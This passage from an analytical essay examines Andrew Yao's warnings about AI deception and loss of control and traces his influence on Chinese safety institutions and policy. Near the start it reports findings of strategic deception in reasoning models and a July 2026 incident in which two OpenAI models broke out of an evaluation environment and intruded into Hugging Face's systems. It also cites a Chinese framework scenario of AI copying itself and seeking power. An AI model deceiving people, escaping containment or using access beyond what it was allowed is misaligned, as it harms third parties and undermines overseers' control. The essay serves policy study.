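By late 2026, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested reasoning models and found warning signs of strategic deception in some of them. This supports the claim that some models will deceive in some conditions, which is weaker than what Yao said. Yao's claim is hard to test because he did not say how intelligent "sufficiently intelligent" is. If a model turns out to be honest, one can always reply that it is not yet intelligent enough.

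An incident in July 2026 is more relevant to loss of control. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal evaluation and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, according to 招, 刘 and 孔 (2026, *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*). The models did something harmful that their developer had tried to prevent. But full loss of control would mean that OpenAI could not stop them afterwards, and 招 and colleagues do not report this. They do not mention deception either.

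Sifakis thinks that some AI companies show off their systems' ability to find security flaws partly to impress the public and put pressure on governments. That is a good reason to discount a demonstration, but a weaker reason to discount this incident, which was an intrusion into another company's computers.

Yao's forecasts of benefits are much easier to check than his warnings. In July 2026 he expected the most exciting period for AI in science and major breakthroughs in education to come within three to five years, and significant progress in quantum AI within five to ten. He also predicted that scientific research would change completely in two or three years. None of the speeches and interviews described here gives a date or probability for a catastrophe. The only dated warning with his name on it is the joint London forecast about cyberattacks.

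### Whether Yao changed his mind

Yao does not describe a change of mind in any of these remarks, so readers can only infer one from the dates. He did not mention danger in his 2021 Kyoto lecture, worried mainly about the owners of machines in June 2023, signed a statement about existential risk that October, and predicted deception in 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between his remarks at the Tsinghua forum and his dialogue with Russell. ChatGPT or Russell may have prompted him, but Yao has confirmed neither explanation. He could also have been worried for years before anyone asked him about it in public.

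Yao added warnings about AI to views he already held. He has not withdrawn his earlier praise of AI or advised his students to work on anything else, so "turn" is too strong a word if it means that he turned against AI. His emphasis has since moved from data security to deception to the limits of computation. His quieter remarks in July 2026 do not show that he has stopped worrying, since he made them at forums on science, universities and quantum technology and had signed the London statement three months before.

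### Warning about AI while building it

Yao's job is to make AI more capable or to train people who will. He became dean of Tsinghua's College of AI after signing a warning about existential risk. In July 2026 he chaired the first academic conference attached to WAIC, which China Newsweek presented as filling a gap in China's ability to run its own leading AI conferences.

This can be read as inconsistent. If someone believes that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and that nobody can yet guarantee otherwise, they have a reason not to help make models more intelligent. Believing that others would do it anyway is a poor excuse for one of the few people whose example might influence them.

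The other reading treats safety as a condition of development. Gong Ke, another speaker at the 2021 Tsinghua forum, defended this view in 财新网's *对话龚克：AI发展必须与安全统一，不发展才是最大的不安全* (2026), whose title calls a failure to develop AI the greatest danger. Gong argues that a lack of absolute safety is no reason to halt AI, and that people should build ethical rules into its engineering. Yao makes a similar connection when he says that people can have a better life if safety governance works. Some of his research could also serve both development and safety, since a model that is good at proving theorems is more capable and might help produce the guarantees he says are missing.

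The second reading fits his words better, but a condition means little unless failing to meet it would stop something. Yao has signed joint texts under which governments would halt or delay dangerous systems, but in his own remarks he has not said what result would convince him that development should stop.

### What the remarks reveal about his private views

Logogram explains in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a study of three of Yao's peers, that Chinese scientists generally avoid public statements that conflict with Communist Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. They have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position, and what they choose to talk about is some indication of what they think. Logogram doubts that their warnings about AI risk are propaganda for foreigners, since many come from speeches in Chinese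 to Chinese audiences. It finds it more plausible that some scientists want to be seen among the world's far-sighted experts. That motive is more likely when a scientist's engagement is recent and thin. Yao's engagement is fairly recent but not thin, since it includes five international meetings in two and a half years.

As early as July 2023, a month after Yao's dialogue with Russell, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", according to MIRI's memo. Yao's general remarks about keeping AI under control were therefore safe to make and reveal little about his own views. His more specific points, about deception and missing guarantees, are more likely to be his own, and so is his use of the phrase "existential risks". A commentary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) treats that phrase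 as part of an American way of defining AI risk, in a contest between countries over the definition, so Yao had safer words available if he only wanted to repeat an official message.

Political caution is also a poor explanation for why Yao said so little about danger in July 2026. Two days before Yao's speech on the limits of AI, Xi Jinping opened the same conference with a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

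## Yao's influence on AI safety in China

Yao could influence AI safety in China by talking to officials, building institutions, or changing what the government says and requires of developers. Each kind of influence needs its own evidence, because an official can meet a scientist and change nothing, and a government can adopt an idea it heard from several people.

### Access to officials

In July 2025, just before WAIC, Yao met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Chen also sits on the Politburo, which makes him one of China's 24 most senior officials. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* lists three other guests: Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft. Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", and the guests agreed that progress had to be balanced with safety. The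 official summary does not specify the dangers they discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably talked about loss of control, which he stressed in public that week. It does not attribute any remark to Yao.

Yao has also spoken bluntly on official platforms. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes his remarks at the July 2024 WAIC, which Premier Li Qiang attended. Yao said that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". This is a starker warning than his remark about deception a year later. He still sat on a panel at WAIC's main forum in 2025, though officials who let a famous scientist speak do not necessarily agree with him.

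Another scientist, Zheng Nanning, had more direct access. Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at a study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Three months later, Zheng said at WAIC that AI that directs its own training could go beyond what people can predict or control. He had not spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI before. The party publishes only summaries of its study sessions, so outsiders cannot tell whether he gave the Politburo the same warning, or whether Yao had influenced him.

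### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Yao's most visible contribution is to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues traced its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents.

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists replying to the American physicist Max Tegmark were enthusiastic about China having one too. The following month, the party's leaders set a goal of establishing a system for supervising AI safety, without saying which risks they meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some websites already claimed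 to represent it. That September, five months before CnAISDA's launch, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name.

CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised the event with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, headed by Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises China's cabinet. Xue chaired the event and Yao gave the keynote, according to the Chinese news site Guangming Online. Yao said that advances such as DeepSeek's cheap models brought new possibilities and new risks, and that China's community of safety researchers was growing. MIRI dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, but Xue's institute confirms the February date in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue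 on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads another Tsinghua centre, presented the network to foreigners in a newspaper article. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as notable figures in building it. They describe Yao's reputation, institutes and warnings, but no decision he made about CnAISDA. He may have contributed mainly by lending it his name and institute, which would still matter because the organisation's main job is to be taken seriously abroad.

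CnAISDA had few powers to do that job. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than a hundred full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although several of its members did. Its website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

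Fu had written that the network had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government provided it, but suggested the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, as one possibility. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, an official from that agency, said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, he was the first official to confirm this. His position at the agency is consistent with the suggestion but does not prove that the agency provided the support.

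Huo was speaking at a three-hour session that CnAISDA organised at WAIC, the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to have safety as an explicit theme. Yao, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yu Xiaohui took part. Yu warned that people could use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered his warning significant because he heads a government-affiliated academy that tests AI and helps to write standards.

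A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion at WAIC for more than 70 people, including foreign science officials. Yao opened it by naming misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as three kinds of risk. He was evidently still worried about danger, though he said little about it in his public speeches that week. He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing of frontier models. CnAISDA now says it will advance research on such tests. That is more than Singer and colleagues found it doing in 2025, but still some way short of having the authority to make companies take the tests.

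### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese officials have become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. Reuters traced this change in an article for The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In September 2024, experts working under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a safety framework with the first explicit scenario for losing control. They wrote that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. A year later, the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. According to a later commentary on its website, the principle covered threats to human survival.

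In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions.

Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC that July contained his first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that by early October the government had released another framework, which warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". In November, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further and published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations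 during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, the blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

"Control" can mean different things in these texts. Arcesati points out that Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Chinese scholars also had no agreed definition of loss of control in AI when researchers at Tsinghua compiled *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The scenario in the 2024 framework is unambiguous, because a system that copies itself and seeks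 power has escaped human control in any sense. Xi's shorter remarks are harder to interpret, and Arcesati is not convinced that China's leaders are worried about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it.

Neither The Straits Times nor DigiChina connects any of these texts to Yao. The 2024 framework and the red lines he had signed in Beijing six months earlier both include self-copying and the pursuit of power. But the framework also includes self-awareness, which is not among the red lines, and people had been discussing the other two ideas internationally for years, so the framework's drafters could have found them without Yao's help.

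In Paris, CnAISDA distributed a proposal for scientific consensus on "red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yao had signed a call for early-warning thresholds in Venice five months earlier, and Xue had signed two of the first three IDAIS statements. This is the clearest link from a text Yao signed to a Chinese document with some government backing. The Chinese version of the proposal is somewhat weaker. It mentions red lines and existential risk, but calls only for "early warning" and leaves out the thresholds.

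### The case for Yao's influence

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA's creation a significant victory for a small group that had long warned of catastrophic risks. They think membership gave these experts more political weight at home. They also see a possible sign of the group's influence in the Politburo's study session of April 2025, two months after the Paris launch.

The argument has some force because Yao and his colleagues raised these risks before the leadership spoke of them so explicitly, they had connections to officials, and some of their wording later appeared in a document with official support. Few other people in China met all three conditions. But Singer and colleagues say only that the group "may" be influencing the leadership.

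They also proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by how seriously leaders took frontier safety at WAIC in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mixed. Li Qiang said that people should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of the year before. The conference issued an action plan that proposed shared safety testing and emergency response but named no agency to carry it out. CnAISDA got its plenary session, and companies signed a revised set of voluntary commitments. Xi's appearance a year later was a much stronger signal, but much else had changed by then, including the ability of Chinese models.

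MIRI's memo quotes Yao, Zeng and Xue alongside Xi, but that does not show that the scientists persuaded the politicians. MIRI also dates China's willingness to cooperate to at least 2017, six years before Yao's first known warnings.

The people who make the case for influence have an interest in it too. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement beside Yao. Oliver Guest had recommended unofficial dialogues in 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment helped run a workshop on AI crises during WAIC in 2025. Working in the field gives them knowledge of it and valuable access to the participants, but also an incentive to think that such work succeeds.

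### The case for caution

Others in China raised these concerns before Yao. In 2019, Fu led the drafting of principles stating that AI should be safe and controllable. In 2021, a government advisory body chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Yao's warnings therefore cannot explain why Chinese policy contains the idea of human control, but they might help explain why it has become more specific.

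Zeng has been at least as outspoken as Yao. In March 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and that July he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In an interview for People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, Zeng argued that it was better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush. The English edition, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), was subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Yao has not called for slower development in his own known remarks. If scientists did change the party's mind, Zeng deserves as much credit as Yao.

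Chinese officials' attention to AI safety can also be explained without the influence of scientists. Writing for DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, the dangers could arise in China, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to show that it takes them seriously. The timing of the policy texts fits this explanation about as well as it fits Yao's influence. Both could be true, because officials who have just discovered a problem may turn to the scientists who described it.

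Xi's wording appears to draw more on the party's own work than on Yao's. In 2026 he asked for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, nearly the same list as in the summary of the 2025 session that Zheng briefed. No comparable phrase can be traced to anything Yao has said on his own.

Safety also remains a small part of the government's work on AI. Singer and colleagues write that China's 2023 rules on generative AI made companies test their products mainly to prevent politically sensitive output, and that leaders have since prioritized economic growth. At WAIC in 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the organization responded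 to the wishes of developing countries, and that China would offer them 5,000 training places over five years.

Yao has spoken in support of this aim. Asked in Paris how to include developing countries, he proposed sending their students to places with more advanced technology and said he wanted the media to carry more of those countries' views. He may have held these opinions for years. But his role in CnAISDA lets the government use an eminent scientist to support its diplomacy, so officials could also be influencing Yao.

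Companies have made only voluntary promises about safety. Seventeen, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. The revised commitments, released at CnAISDA's plenary, included preventing risks in undefined "frontier fields" and dropped the original's references to AI agents. Concordia AI found that the published examples of how companies kept the commitments were generic and revealed little about any individual company.

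### Yao's name in Washington

Yao's reputation has been useful to Americans who want to cooperate with China on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026, which Xue and Zeng joined from China. Zeng was asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, or Yao when he spoke of "existential risks". The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

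Zeng agreed there was a danger but did not discuss Yao. He said nobody had scientific evidence or a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Later, citing Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's work on the limits of proof, he argued that a mathematical proof of complete safety might be impossible. He said people should aim for as much safety as they can get. Yao had named "Provably Safe AGI" as a promising direction in 2024. Zeng was evidently not repeating Yao's views, which makes their agreement about the danger more persuasive. Xue answered a different question, about whether international cooperation was working, and said it was "not enough and not very effective".

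The question paired Yao with Hinton to show that eminent scientists in both countries were worried. For an American audience, this weakens the objection that only Westerners would slow down for safety. It is evidence of Yao's standing abroad, not of his influence in Beijing. The event did not persuade everyone in Washington. Fox News said Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance ...", and a Washington Post editorial called such cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

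### The US–China talks on AI

Two weeks after the Sanders event, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI. The two governments had held only one earlier round, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of nuclear weapons.

The new talks began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that week, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the governments agreed to continue the talks in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 20 November, the day after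 meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent added that both sides wanted to keep people involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting gives little further detail.

Neither Xinhua nor Global Times mentions Yao. The case that he influenced the talks rests on the unofficial meetings before them. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) writes that experts at IDAIS and similar dialogues were already discussing many of the technical questions that the governments would face. She names AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as the best places to start, the same two subjects Yao and the other London signatories had chosen in April. Xiao is well informed but not neutral, since she is deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, which runs a dialogue of its own.

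That dialogue is older than IDAIS. Fu's centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Kelly, Beall and Elmgren also presented methods for spotting early signs of loss of control to Chinese researchers and officials during a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, which they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). Because there are so many channels, the fact that an official agreement came after IDAIS is not enough to credit IDAIS with it.

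The channel for AI incidents shows how hard attribution is. On 31 August, Xiao proposed emergency contact points between the two governments, and less than four weeks later they agreed to something similar. Negotiators may well have been working on it before she published. Concordia AI, Carnegie and two Tsinghua institutes had held their workshop on AI crises more than a year earlier, and Yao had signed a call for international coordination on AI emergencies in Venice in 2024. Any of these could have helped make the idea familiar. Xiao thought that the main obstacles were political by then and that progress would depend on whether the two governments trusted each other enough to hold back new sanctions and technology restrictions before they met.
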